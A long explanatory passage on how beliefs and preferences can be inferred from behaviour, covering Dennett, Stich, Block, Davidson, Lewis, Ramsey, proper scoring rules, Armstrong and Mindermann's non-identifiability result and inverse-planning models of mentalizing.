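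Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. These rules determine everything that happens, and nothing is hidden. Yet a group of five cells called a glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four ticks, and people who know about gliders can predict a great deal without checking each cell. With enough gliders and other such objects, one could build a computer that plays chess. An observer who realised this could predict a later state of the grid by looking for a good chess move, instead of following a few trillion cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

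Using someone's beliefs to predict that he will duck if we throw a brick at him saves a similar amount of work. We could never make that prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. Using beliefs saves so much work that we can tolerate being wrong fairly often.

A belief can still be an abstraction. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of the objects that have them. He admits that such abstractions are easy to invent, and gives the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. We take centres of gravity more seriously because they help us predict things such as which chairs will fall over.

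Critics have found it hard to tell how real this makes beliefs. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of an emerging consensus that there are "strictly speaking" no such things as beliefs, though we can hardly do without the word. Dennett had also called beliefs perfectly objective. The two remarks are compatible if the pattern is objective and there is no separate thing behind it, but he did not always put it so carefully. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test of whether a physical system has a pattern, based on how hard it is to interpret the system as having it. If the pattern really fits, a short program can do the interpreting, so an interpretation that needs a long list of special instructions would be weak evidence that the system has the pattern.

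### When two interpretations tie

Two people can find different real patterns in the same dots. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones sees a plain bar code with many errors. Brown has noticed some regularity in the errors, so he uses a longer description and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says the simpler pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his sums are easier and he can place more bets.

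Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions. Brown is right on some of these occasions and Jones on others, with no regularity that would help either improve his account. One day Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Dennett denies that this shows Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones treats the failure as an error he had allowed for, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. If the two accounts do equally well over a lifetime, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of what she believed.

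Many people will feel that there must have been a fact about something so serious. Dennett concedes that evidence for Brown's prediction would build up in the last seconds, and that a detailed enough physical study might have found it earlier. But Brown and Jones both ignored such details to keep their methods usable. The case depends on no third interpretation doing better than both of theirs for a reasonable amount of effort. Dennett says only that there need not be one, which is fair, but this leaves open how often real people are like Ella.

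In *True Believers*, Dennett thought that complete ties between very different interpretations were negligible in practice for human beings. He cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, in which a short coded message may have several unrelated solutions but a long one almost always has only one. Someone who has seen a great deal of Ella's life is like a code-breaker with a very long message. The remaining gaps are likely to be small, and Dennett thought small gaps were common.

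### The wrong change

Dennett's example of a small gap came from Stephen Stich, the philosopher who described Mrs T. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), Stich objects that an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, and that people are not like this. An astronaut who can see an asteroid through his window may forget to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. A boy selling lemonade gives Stich two cents too little change. Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat him. Stich argues that if we could describe only rational agents, we could not describe these mistakes, and psychologists who study mistakes in reasoning would have nothing to study.

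Dennett accepted that people are not perfectly rational. He started by assuming perfect rationality and revised downwards where necessary, but he resisted building a fixed allowance for irrationality into the idea of belief. Stich quotes him comparing this to adding a rule to chess that a game with up to a certain number of illegal moves is still legal.

He returned to the boy in a reply to Stich, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). Suppose a glass costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back a dime and a penny. If she points out the mistake, we expect him to be surprised, because he believed he had given the right change, and to hand over two more cents, because he wants to be honest and can see that 25 minus 12 is 13. The intentional stance works well for these predictions, but it is much harder to say which false belief led to the mistake. He may have thought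 that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or that he had picked up three pennies. Perhaps he was watching a dog and had no particular view about the coins.

A few questions might rule some of these out. If he says straight away that 25 minus 12 is 13, he probably isn't confused about subtraction. He probably is confused if he gives 11 cents to every customer who pays with a quarter. But suppose he has made the mistake once and each explanation fits everything he would say or do. Dennett thinks the question of exactly what he believed then has no answer. *True Believers* likewise holds that the method gives no stable verdict about people who contradict or deceive themselves because there is no stable answer about what they believe.

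Stich and Dennett disagree less about the boy than they seem to. Both would say that he thought he had given the right change and that he slipped. A psychologist might still discover what went wrong, for instance that the boy mistook one coin for another. Dennett could accept this as a discovery about how the boy's mind works but deny that it has to correspond to a belief the boy has, such as that a dime and a penny make 13 cents.

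Stich's more damaging point is that we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal reasoner, when we find their mistakes puzzling. He imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied that there was danger, but nobody proved the theorem needed to show this until six months later, so nobody thinks he should have known. Otto has memorised the rule that he must evacuate the building when a red light flashes, but he sees the light, does nothing, and says that it never occurred to him. We don't know what to make of Otto, and start to wonder about his motives. An ideal reasoner would have made neither mistake, but we can imagine making only Oscar's.

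Dennett also defended his view by arguing that natural selection has made us largely rational. Stich replied that selection favours useful beliefs, and that false beliefs are sometimes more useful than true ones. For example, an animal with plenty to eat does well to avoid everything that resembles a food that once made it ill, although most of those foods are harmless.

Stich is probably right about how we judge people, and we easily understand the boy's mistake because most of us have made it. But his account would change only the standard we compare people to. Someone could accept that we interpret others by asking what we would do in their place and still hold that having a belief means fitting such an interpretation.

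### Beliefs and opinions

In "How to Change Your Mind", a chapter of *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett distinguishes beliefs from opinions, following the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. The distinction matters to anyone who asks people what they believe. Beliefs, in Dennett's sense, are the states we attribute when we predict what someone will do, while opinions are commitments to the truth of particular sentences. A dog that hears its owner pick up the lead may believe it is about to go for a walk, but it has no opinion about this because it has no sentences to commit itself to.

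*True Believers* describes having an opinion as roughly betting that a sentence is true. Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits were birds. Told that they were not, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett doubts that anyone could really believe that rabbits are birds without some strange story behind it. The man had bet money on the sentence, but he presumably did not otherwise act as if rabbits were birds. Mrs T may have been in a similar position, since she was still committed to her sentence about McKinley after the beliefs that went with it had gone.

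Dennett also thought that conversation makes us more precise. He gave the example of a customer who asks for baked beans and gets the reply "Yes sir. How many?" The customer wanted beans but had no number in mind. Dennett thought that people similarly ask us to put inexact convictions into exact words. *If you want my opinion* (2007), a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, explains that for Dennett this is what it means to make up one's mind. Someone asks for our opinion, we stop deliberating and put a half-formed thought into words, and we are then committed to those words.

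If this is right, a questionnaire may reveal only opinions. People who tick "agree" beside "Most politicians are dishonest" have committed themselves to a sentence, but this alone does not tell us whether they would trust a politician with their wallet. A person's opinions can also be mostly false while their beliefs are mostly true. Dennett imagines that everything the Greek philosopher Democritus wrote about physics was false. Democritus would still have known where he lived and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

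The gap between what people say and the beliefs they act on is often small. A woman who says there is milk in the fridge will usually go there when she wants some, and her sentence then describes the belief that guides her. The gap is likely to be wider in politics, physics and religion, where people can hold an opinion for years without doing anything that depends on it. Opinions are still worth knowing about because they can change how people behave. A man who has publicly called a bridge unsafe, for example, may avoid it to stay consistent.

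### The machine with a table

The philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough to give something a mind. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written and stored every conversation of that length in which one side always makes sense. When a questioner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and prints the next line. When she types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. If she asks whether a bridge is safe and then asks why, the machine prints sensible answers to both questions.

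Block concluded that such a machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking. He was writing about intelligence, but the example works equally well for belief. We can predict the machine's conversation very well by taking the intentional stance, yet the machine only looks up lines in a table. It seems wrong to say that it believes anything about bridges.

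A defender of Dennett can reply by pointing to the size of the table. Suppose, very conservatively, that a questioner could sensibly type only ten things at each turn. After fifty turns, there are 10⁵⁰ possible conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett calls this kind of growth combinatorial explosion and thinks it limits what could be going on inside any real believer. A system that copes with an open-ended range of situations can't have a stored response for each one, so it must have some compact way of representing the world. His test looks only at behaviour, but he argues that in practice nothing could pass it without complicated internal workings.

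This is a good reason to be impressed when a system of ordinary size answers thousands of unexpected questions sensibly, but it is an incomplete reply to Block. He agreed that nobody could build the machine, and said that this was beside the point. If predictability is all there is to belief, a machine that was predictable in the right way would have beliefs however it worked. We can also imagine a bigger table that controls a robot for a lifetime, which would answer the objection that an hour of typing is not enough because the machine can't walk to the baker's or remember the conversation next week.

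Dennett had already accepted something close to this. Stich reports Dennett's example of Sally, a robot whose program produces the same actions as a woman called Mary by a different method of computation. Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, but Dennett says that ascribing all of Mary's beliefs and desires to Sally predicts Sally's actions just as well. Block's machine is a version of Sally that uses a very crude method of computation. Dennett could say that it too has beliefs, and that this sounds absurd only because we picture a small machine with a short list.

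Elsewhere Dennett was less willing to ignore what is inside. He allowed that we might be startled to learn that some "people" were puppets controlled by Martians, and that this would upset our view of them. Stich asks why it should, since the puppets are exactly as predictable as before and their beliefs ought to be unaffected. A defender of Dennett might answer that the pattern belongs to the Martians, because we could predict the puppets even better if we knew what the Martians wanted. That answer works if the Martians have plans of their own, but less well if each Martian simply makes his puppet do whatever a person in its place would do. Most of us would still hesitate to say that the puppet believed anything, which suggests that our idea of belief places some requirement on what goes on inside.

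### Does something inside explain the pattern?

Representationalists would say that having a belief requires an inner state of the right kind. For Jerry Fodor, that state is a sentence in an inner language, written in the brain. On this view, if attributing a belief to someone predicts their behaviour well, that is evidence that they have the belief, much as spots are evidence of measles but are not the disease itself.

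Fodor's view gives a simple explanation of why the intentional stance works. As Dennett describes it, an orderly process in the head produces behaviour that fits the person's beliefs, and accidents such as tiredness and distraction add errors. The program that printed the bar code worked the same way.

But Dennett also shows that a different process can produce nearly the same picture. He began with black dots scattered more thickly around five places in each row, so that the edges were blurred. He then repeatedly chose a small group of dots at random and gave them all the colour most of them already had. Squares with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although no part of the process contained a description of a square. He suggests that our behaviour may be orderly for similar reasons. Evolution and learning have produced brains that do sensible things without necessarily storing a separate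 sentence for each belief, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

In 1981 Dennett expected some version of Fodor's inner-language theory to prove correct, if interpreted generously, because nobody had thought of another way for a brain of limited size to do so much. But he denied that the theory had to be true for people to have beliefs. Whether there is a pattern in behaviour and whether there is a matching pattern in the brain are separate empirical questions.

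A representationalist can reply that a belief that is only a pattern of behaviour explains nothing. If taking the road bridge is part of believing that the footbridge is closed, the man's belief can hardly be what made him take it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum make a similar objection in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). The tendencies that dispositionalists identify with a belief come and go together, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that psychologists explain such facts by a stored representation that produces all the tendencies, which dispositionalism leaves out.

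Dennett thought his critics had too narrow an idea of causes. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it. Changing what the sign means changes the size of the crowd, but changing the lettering hardly does. This tells us something about what causes the crowd, and we had to talk about people's beliefs to find it out.

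This answers the charge where a belief makes a difference to what happens, but it is less convincing where someone has two beliefs and acts on only one. Suppose the man knows that the footbridge is closed and also believes that his sister is working at a garden centre on the road. Either belief alone would have sent him by the road. We still think it possible that he went only because of the bridge and had forgotten about his sister. Stich and two colleagues argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate states because it makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a part in a particular action. A representationalist can say that one stored state was active and the other was not. An interpretationist must find some difference in the man's wider behaviour, such as whether he looked for his sister as he passed, or say that there was no fact about which belief he acted on.

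Stich retells a strong example of Dennett's that supports Dennett's own side. A Frenchman called Jacques shoots another, Pierre, in Trafalgar Square, and a detective arrests him on the spot. Tom reads about the murder in the *Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, although they learned of it in very different ways and will do very different things as a result. It is hard to believe that they share one kind of inner state. Stich replies that their states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. That seems reasonable, but it gives up some of the precision that made inner states attractive, because whether Jacques and Boris share a belief now depends partly on why we want to know.

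If belief requires particular inner states, science could also show that nobody has beliefs. On Fodor's theory, this would follow if brain scientists found no separately stored sentences. Stich accepts this sort of risk for his own theory. It seems more likely that we would give up such a theory than stop saying that the man believes the bridge is closed. Yet when we learn how the behaviour of Block's table or the Martian puppets is produced, we are willing to say that they have no beliefs after all. Perhaps our ordinary idea of belief requires something inside the agent that tracks the world and guides what the agent does, but leaves open whether it has the structure of a sentence.

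### How much could answers prove?

For an interpretationist, there are no facts about an agent's beliefs beyond the whole pattern of what it does and would do. Answers are part of this pattern, so enough of them, together with enough of the agent's other behaviour, can settle what it believes, though no single answer can. When Ella says that she is happy, Brown and Jones each have to decide whether to treat her remark as part of the pattern or as an error, and they may decide differently. If they knew everything she would do in any circumstances, they would also know what she believes. If their interpretations still fit equally well, asking her more questions wouldn't help, because there would be nothing more to find out.

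A representationalist thinks that answers are effects of beliefs, so answers can always mislead. Even a complete record of what an agent would say and do does not strictly prove that it has beliefs, because Block's table could produce the same record. There may also be a fact about what the boy at the lemonade stand believed even if no question could bring it out. In practice, representationalists are about as confident as anyone else about other people's beliefs, because we know a great deal about what people are like, and nobody's answers come from a table larger than the Earth. The two sides differ more when the thing that answers is built very differently from us.

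Both sides also have to justify the step from words to belief. *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, a post on a philosophy blog, criticises Dennett for treating this step as prior to any theory. On a thin idea of belief, people believe whatever they sincerely say they believe, so a sincere answer can hardly be wrong. But a thin belief is close to what Dennett called an opinion, and it may be little help in predicting what the person will do.

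Suppose the customer asks the boy what he was thinking, and he says, "I thought a dime and a penny made thirteen." A representationalist will ask whether a thought like that led him to pick up those coins. An interpretationist will ask whether the belief he reports fits the other things he does with money. If several explanations fit equally well, she may conclude that his mistake had no such precise content until he was asked to describe it.

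## How many different sets of beliefs fit the same answers and choices?

Anyone who interprets the boy's remark about the dime and the penny already understands English, so she assumes that by "thirteen" he means 13 and asks only what he believed. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) asked what justifies this assumption. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he considers an interpreter who does not understand a speaker's language and has no detailed information about his beliefs or intentions. Davidson called her task radical interpretation and argued that she has to work out what the speaker means and what he believes at the same time.

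### An untranslated word

Suppose the hiker comes down into a valley whose language no outsider has learned. It is drizzling, and a shepherd looks up and says "Garo." She could guess that "garo" means "It is raining" if she knew he believed it was raining, and she could tell what he believed if she knew what the word meant, but she knows neither. The word might mean "It is snowing", and the shepherd might have mistaken the drizzle for snow because his eyesight is bad. Or it might mean "The spirits are angry", which he believes whenever he gets wet. She can keep a wrong translation for a long time if she makes a matching mistake about his beliefs.

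According to Davidson, the interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what it means. For example, she can see that the shepherd accepts "garo" on wet days and rejects it on dry ones. To work out what it means, she needs the principle of charity, the assumption that he is mostly right, as far as she can judge, about things such as rain falling on his own head. "It is raining" is then a better translation than "It is snowing", which would make him wrong nearly every time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence means looking for an interpretation that makes the shepherd's beliefs largely consistent with each other, and correspondence means looking for one that makes them largely fit the world around him.

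Once an interpreter has translated enough of a speaker's sentences, she can also catch him in a mistake. If he says "garo", which she translates as "it's raining", when a neighbour has emptied a bucket from an upstairs window, she can conclude that he wrongly believes it is raining. She can do this only because she worked out the word's meaning on days when she assumed he was right. An interpreter who relies on the principle of charity can therefore find the speaker wrong about some things, but not about nearly everything.

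Davidson thought charity was unavoidable, because an interpreter who could not find a speaker largely consistent and right by her own standards would have no reason to suppose that he was saying anything at all. This is persuasive for talk about rain and sheep, where it is hard to see how else the hiker could begin, but less so when the shepherd talks about spirits. If the hiker insisted on agreeing with him there too, she might translate a sincere remark about angry spirits as a remark about air pressure. She can also judge him only by her own beliefs, so if she is charitable she will tend to attribute her own errors to him.

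### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) tried to list everything that limits how we may interpret a person. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what each particle in his body is doing, but nothing yet about his beliefs, desires or language. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts could determine Karl's beliefs, desires and language, and was not proposing a way to investigate people.

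His version of charity allows Karl to disagree with us. Karl should believe what we would have believed if we had lived his life. If he grew up where everybody said the earth was flat and had no evidence against it, we should expect him to believe that it is flat. His desires should also come from basic values that we roughly share, with some allowance for upbringing, such as whether he learned to like raw eel. A second principle, rationalization, requires his beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then.

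The other four principles involve language. Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to say only what is true, given the meanings we assign to their words. Those meanings should follow from a finite set of reasonably simple rules. What he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive. Finally, his beliefs should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

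Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and everything he has had the chance to learn, treating his utterances like any other movements. Only then would he assign meanings to Karl's words. On this approach, the man's crossing the footbridge with his shopping is evidence of his beliefs, and his "yes" gets no special weight. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

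Lewis accepted that these principles sometimes conflict, as they might for a compulsive thief with confused desires, and that there may then be several equally good compromises. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every principle perfectly. A proof that they could, he wrote, would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this his credo, and it protects his view from any counterexample, because he could always blame a tie on an undiscovered principle. Dennett, by contrast, accepted that when two sets tie, there is no further fact about which is correct.

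### How far would you walk to ask the way?

Lewis's principle of rationalization uses decision theory, which describes how a rational person's choices depend on her beliefs and desires. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already used this dependence to measure belief in his essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. In one example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks that one of the roads is probably right, and he can see someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the shorter the detour he will make to ask.

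Suppose that taking the right road is worth 10 units more to him than taking the wrong one. If his credence that he has picked the right road is p, then a reliable answer is worth 10(1 − p) to him, because without it he would lose 10 units with probability 1 − p. If he would give up at most 2 units on a detour to ask, then 10(1 − p) = 2, so his credence is 0.8.

This calculation needs the values 10 and 2, and Ramsey had a way to find those from choices too. He began with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose a man who prefers wine to water can choose between wine if heads and water if tails, or water if heads and wine if tails. If he doesn't mind which he gets, his credence in heads must be 1/2. An observer can then use the coin to measure how much he values other drinks. If he is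 indifferent between a guaranteed beer and a coin toss for wine or water, beer is halfway between them in value. More tosses divide the scale more finely. To find his credence that the bridge is safe, the observer offers him wine if it is safe and water if it is not, and looks for a drink he values exactly as much as that offer. If wine is worth 1, water 0 and that drink 0.75, his credence is 0.75.

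Davidson admired decision theory but thought Ramsey's method could not help a radical interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that someone has to describe the bets to the agent in words he understands. The shepherd cannot accept a bet on whether the bridge is safe until the hiker can say "The bridge is safe" in the shepherd's language.

### Paying for an honest number

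Finding the exact point at which somebody is indifferent takes many offers, so economists often use a scoring rule instead, a formula that pays people according to the credence they report and what then happens. It is easy to choose a formula that rewards misreporting. Suppose a man reports r as the chance of rain, and receives r dollars if it rains and 1 − r dollars if it stays dry. If his credence in rain is 0.8, he will expect to earn most by reporting 1, because raising r adds as much to his payment if it rains as it takes away if it stays dry, and he thinks rain is four times as likely.

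A quadratic rule removes this temptation. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry. If his credence in rain is p, his expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The man's report affects only the last term. That term is a square, so he maximizes his expected payment by reporting r = p, which makes the term zero. With a credence of 0.8, he expects 84 cents if he reports 0.8, 83 cents if he reports 0.7 or 0.9, and 80 cents if he reports 0.6 or 1.

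The proof assumes that he wants as many dollars as possible on average. If he dislikes risk, he may prefer to report 0.5, which earns 75 cents whatever the weather. It also assumes that a dollar is worth as much to him when it rains as when it does not.

### A dollar in the rain

Suppose someone is indifferent between getting $1 if it rains and getting $1 if it stays dry. Let p be her credence in rain. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, then p = 1 − p, so p is 1/2. But suppose she sells ice cream and earns so little on wet days that a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains. Her indifference now means 2p = 1 − p, so p is 1/3.

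Offering the ice-cream seller more bets on the weather will not reveal whether her credence in rain is 1/2 or 1/3. Suppose a bet pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it is dry, and that twice the dollars are worth twice as much in either weather. Someone with a credence of 1/2 who values dollars equally in both gives the bet a value of x/2 + y/2. The seller, who has a credence of 1/3 and values a dollar twice as much in rain, gives it 2 × x/3 + 2y/3. Her value is always four thirds of the other person's, so they rank all such bets in the same order. The quadratic rule fails in the same way, because the seller does best by reporting 1/2 even though she believes the chance of rain is 1/3.

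Economists describe the value of a dollar to her as state-dependent. Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition guards against part of this problem, but his method still requires knowing what the prizes are worth to her in rain and in dry weather. An observer could try to find out from how long she will work for a dollar on a day she knows is wet, but he would have to assume that she finds the work no more unpleasant in the rain. Few people would worry about this for a small bet on the colour of a ball, because hardly anybody values money more when the ball is red. The problem is much more serious for bets on events that matter to the person betting, such as a war or her own death.

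Hattiangadi and Stefánsson found a similar gap in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson and Lewis both relied on. The theory starts from how much a person would welcome one piece of news compared with another. Ethan Bolker proved that if her preferences meet certain conditions, there are credences and desirabilities that fit them. But the preferences fix only the product of credence and desirability, with the scale set so that no news at all has a desirability of 0.

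A writer waiting to hear from a publisher might have preferences that fit a credence of 0.4 that the publisher will accept her novel, with a desirability of 30, and a credence of 0.5 that the summer will be warm, with a desirability of 6. Her preferences would then also fit credences of 0.6 and 0.55, with desirabilities of 20 and about 5.5. Credence times desirability is still 12 for the acceptance and 3 for the warm summer, and we can adjust all her other credences and desirabilities to match, as long as nothing she considers is as bad as −60 on the original scale. She thinks a warm summer is more likely than an acceptance on the first interpretation, but less likely on the second.

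Lewis could reply that charity breaks the tie. If six publishers have already turned the novel down, the writer ought to have the lower credence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter can apply charity in this way only if he already knows how the writer understands her evidence and what she believed before she had it. They also argue that each of the other decision theories they examine leaves a similar tie, requires more consistency than real people have, or uses information that the interpreter could not get from physical facts. Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive beliefs from physics and choices alone. It is less of a problem for the writer's friends, because they share her language and know how she reacted to earlier rejections.

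### When people can see the incentives

Scoring rules also have to work on people who do not calculate expected payments. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a scoring rule that economists had designed to work even when people dislike risk. It pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, here $8, rather than amounts of money. Everyone who wants the prize should want the best chance of winning it, however cautious they are.

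Students at the University of Pittsburgh reported how likely it was that the computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one. The researchers told them the probability beforehand, for example 8 in 10, so an honest student would report that number. A student who reported q had a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue. All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chance of winning with either urn for each possible report. A second group saw these chances too and had a calculator that combined the two into one, while a third group saw no figures.

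In the group that saw the figures, 41.5 per cent of reports differed from the number participants had been told. The rate was 32.5 per cent with the calculator and 21.7 per cent without any figures. When the true probability was not one half, more than half of the first group's reports were wrong, and most of the wrong ones were shifted towards one half.

Reporting a probability closer to 50–50 is tempting because it can raise a student's chance of winning with one urn by more than it lowers it with the other. If the true probability of red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 instead raises her chance from 36 to 51 per cent if the urn is blue and lowers it from 96 to 91 per cent if it is red. Her overall chance still drops from 84 to 83 per cent, because blue is much less likely. Several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50–50 because it gave them a 75 per cent chance whichever urn it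 was. Students' general attitude to risk did not predict who would do this.

In another group, students learned the figures only gradually, through feedback after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. When the researchers removed all mention of beliefs and asked people to choose among the pairs of chances, most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance.

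Errors like these can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on why more men than women choose to compete in tournaments. Men were more overconfident than women when participants did not see the figures, which helped to explain the difference in willingness to compete, as in the original study. The gap in confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures.

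Ramsey wanted to learn what people believe from what they choose, without relying on their word. In this experiment, the most accurate reports came from people who could not see what they were choosing between and had only been told that honesty would pay. This is closer to asking people what they believe than to offering them a bet. The experiment used probabilities that the students had just read, so it did not measure how large the distortion would be for beliefs they had formed themselves. But *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a later review by the same economists, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods generally discourage truthful reports.

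### The man who hates bread

All of these methods assume that people at least try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They gave the observer a complete and correct list of what an agent would do in every situation, which they call its policy. The observer has to explain this policy as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to how much the agent wants each action in each situation. The planner turns these wants into actions, and includes any biases and mistakes.

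We can describe the man who goes to the baker by the road bridge on Saturday mornings in three ways. In the first, everything he does has a reward of 1, everything he doesn't do has a reward of 0, and his planner always chooses the action with the highest reward, so he is perfectly rational. In the second, every 1 becomes −1 and his planner always chooses the action with the lowest reward, so he buys bread even though he hates buying it. In the third, he wants nothing, and his planner would produce the same actions whatever the rewards were. All three descriptions fit everything he would ever do, so watching him for longer cannot rule any of them out.

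Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any correct description of the man has to yield his policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But a programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write any of the three strange descriptions, so they are about as simple as a correct description can be.

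Simplicity does not help with more sensible descriptions either. Suppose we say that the man likes bread, dislikes long walks and tends to forget when the baker closes. If we put a minus sign in front of his likes and dislikes and another in front of his planner, the description predicts exactly the same behaviour. It now reverses everything he wants, but it is hardly any longer. These results hold for any programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is much longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify all his biases in detail.

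Dennett used short descriptions to decide which patterns are real, and he expected good interpretations of a person to differ only slightly. But here two short descriptions of the same man disagree about whether he wants to eat.

We have a good reason to ignore the perverse description, but it depends on what we know about how people came to exist, which a list of the man's actions does not include. An agent that always found the worst action would have to be as clever as one that always found the best, and natural selection is unlikely to have produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue similarly that people often agree about what somebody wants and where he has gone wrong, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from behaviour alone.

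### Does the result apply to beliefs?

The theorem is about preferences and doesn't address beliefs, because it assumes that the agent knows its situation. Reversing the man's desires and his planner doesn't change what he believes. Even if he hates bread and is very bad at avoiding it, he still takes the road because he thinks the footbridge is closed.

However, we can similarly explain his behavior with a different belief. We can say that he believes the footbridge is open but treats open bridges as other people treat closed ones. If he tells the hiker that it is closed, we can add that he always says the opposite of what he thinks, or that he uses "closed" to mean "open". Nothing he says or does will refute us, so, as with the shepherd, the hiker can't tell what he believes.

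Beliefs are harder to reverse than desires, though, because they depend on evidence as well as guiding actions. The man saw workmen taping off the bridge, so we have to say that the sight of the tape convinced him the bridge was open, and that his odd habits exactly correct for the way his senses mislead him. We also cannot reverse all his credences at once. If he gives each face of a die a credence of 1/6, the reversed credences are 5/6 each. These add up to 5, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one face will come up. We could say that his beliefs are incoherent as well, but we would then have little reason left to call them beliefs.

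An observer can therefore rule out most of these rivals if she assumes that people usually believe what they see, draw sensible conclusions from it and act accordingly. She can't derive these assumptions from the man's behaviour, since she needs them to interpret it. But Davidson and Lewis made much the same assumptions, and these are specific enough to use in a computer model.

### The missing food truck

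Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a model of this kind to test whether it matched people's judgements. In their main example, a student leaves his office to get lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, but he walks past it and round a building until he sees the Lebanese truck in the other space. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck. People who watched an animation of this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appeared.

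The model calculates how likely a rational student would be to take this path, given each combination of beliefs and desires. It then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each combination, given the path. This is called inverse planning because planning goes the other way, from beliefs and desires to a path.

A simplified version shows how a belief and a desire can be inferred together from the path. Suppose the student likes either Mexican or Lebanese food best, with Korean second, and expects to find either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck behind the building. We take the four combinations of belief and desire to be equally likely at first. Suppose also that he walks round the building with probability 0.9 if he expects his favourite to be there and 0.1 if he does not. When he sees the Lebanese truck, he turns back with probability 0.9 if he prefers Mexican food and 0.1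 if he prefers Lebanese.

After we have watched him do both, the probability that he likes Mexican food best and expected the Mexican truck is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The same method gives 0.09 that he likes Mexican food best but expected the Lebanese truck, 0.09 that he likes Lebanese food best and expected the Lebanese truck, and 0.01 that he likes Lebanese food best but expected the Mexican truck. We can therefore be 90 per cent sure that he likes Mexican food best and 82 per cent sure that he expected the Mexican truck.

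If he always went for the food he liked least, the same path would make us 90 per cent sure that his favourite was Lebanese. We would still be 82 per cent sure that he had expected the Mexican truck. As with the man who hates bread, reversing both the desires and the planner does not change the belief we infer.

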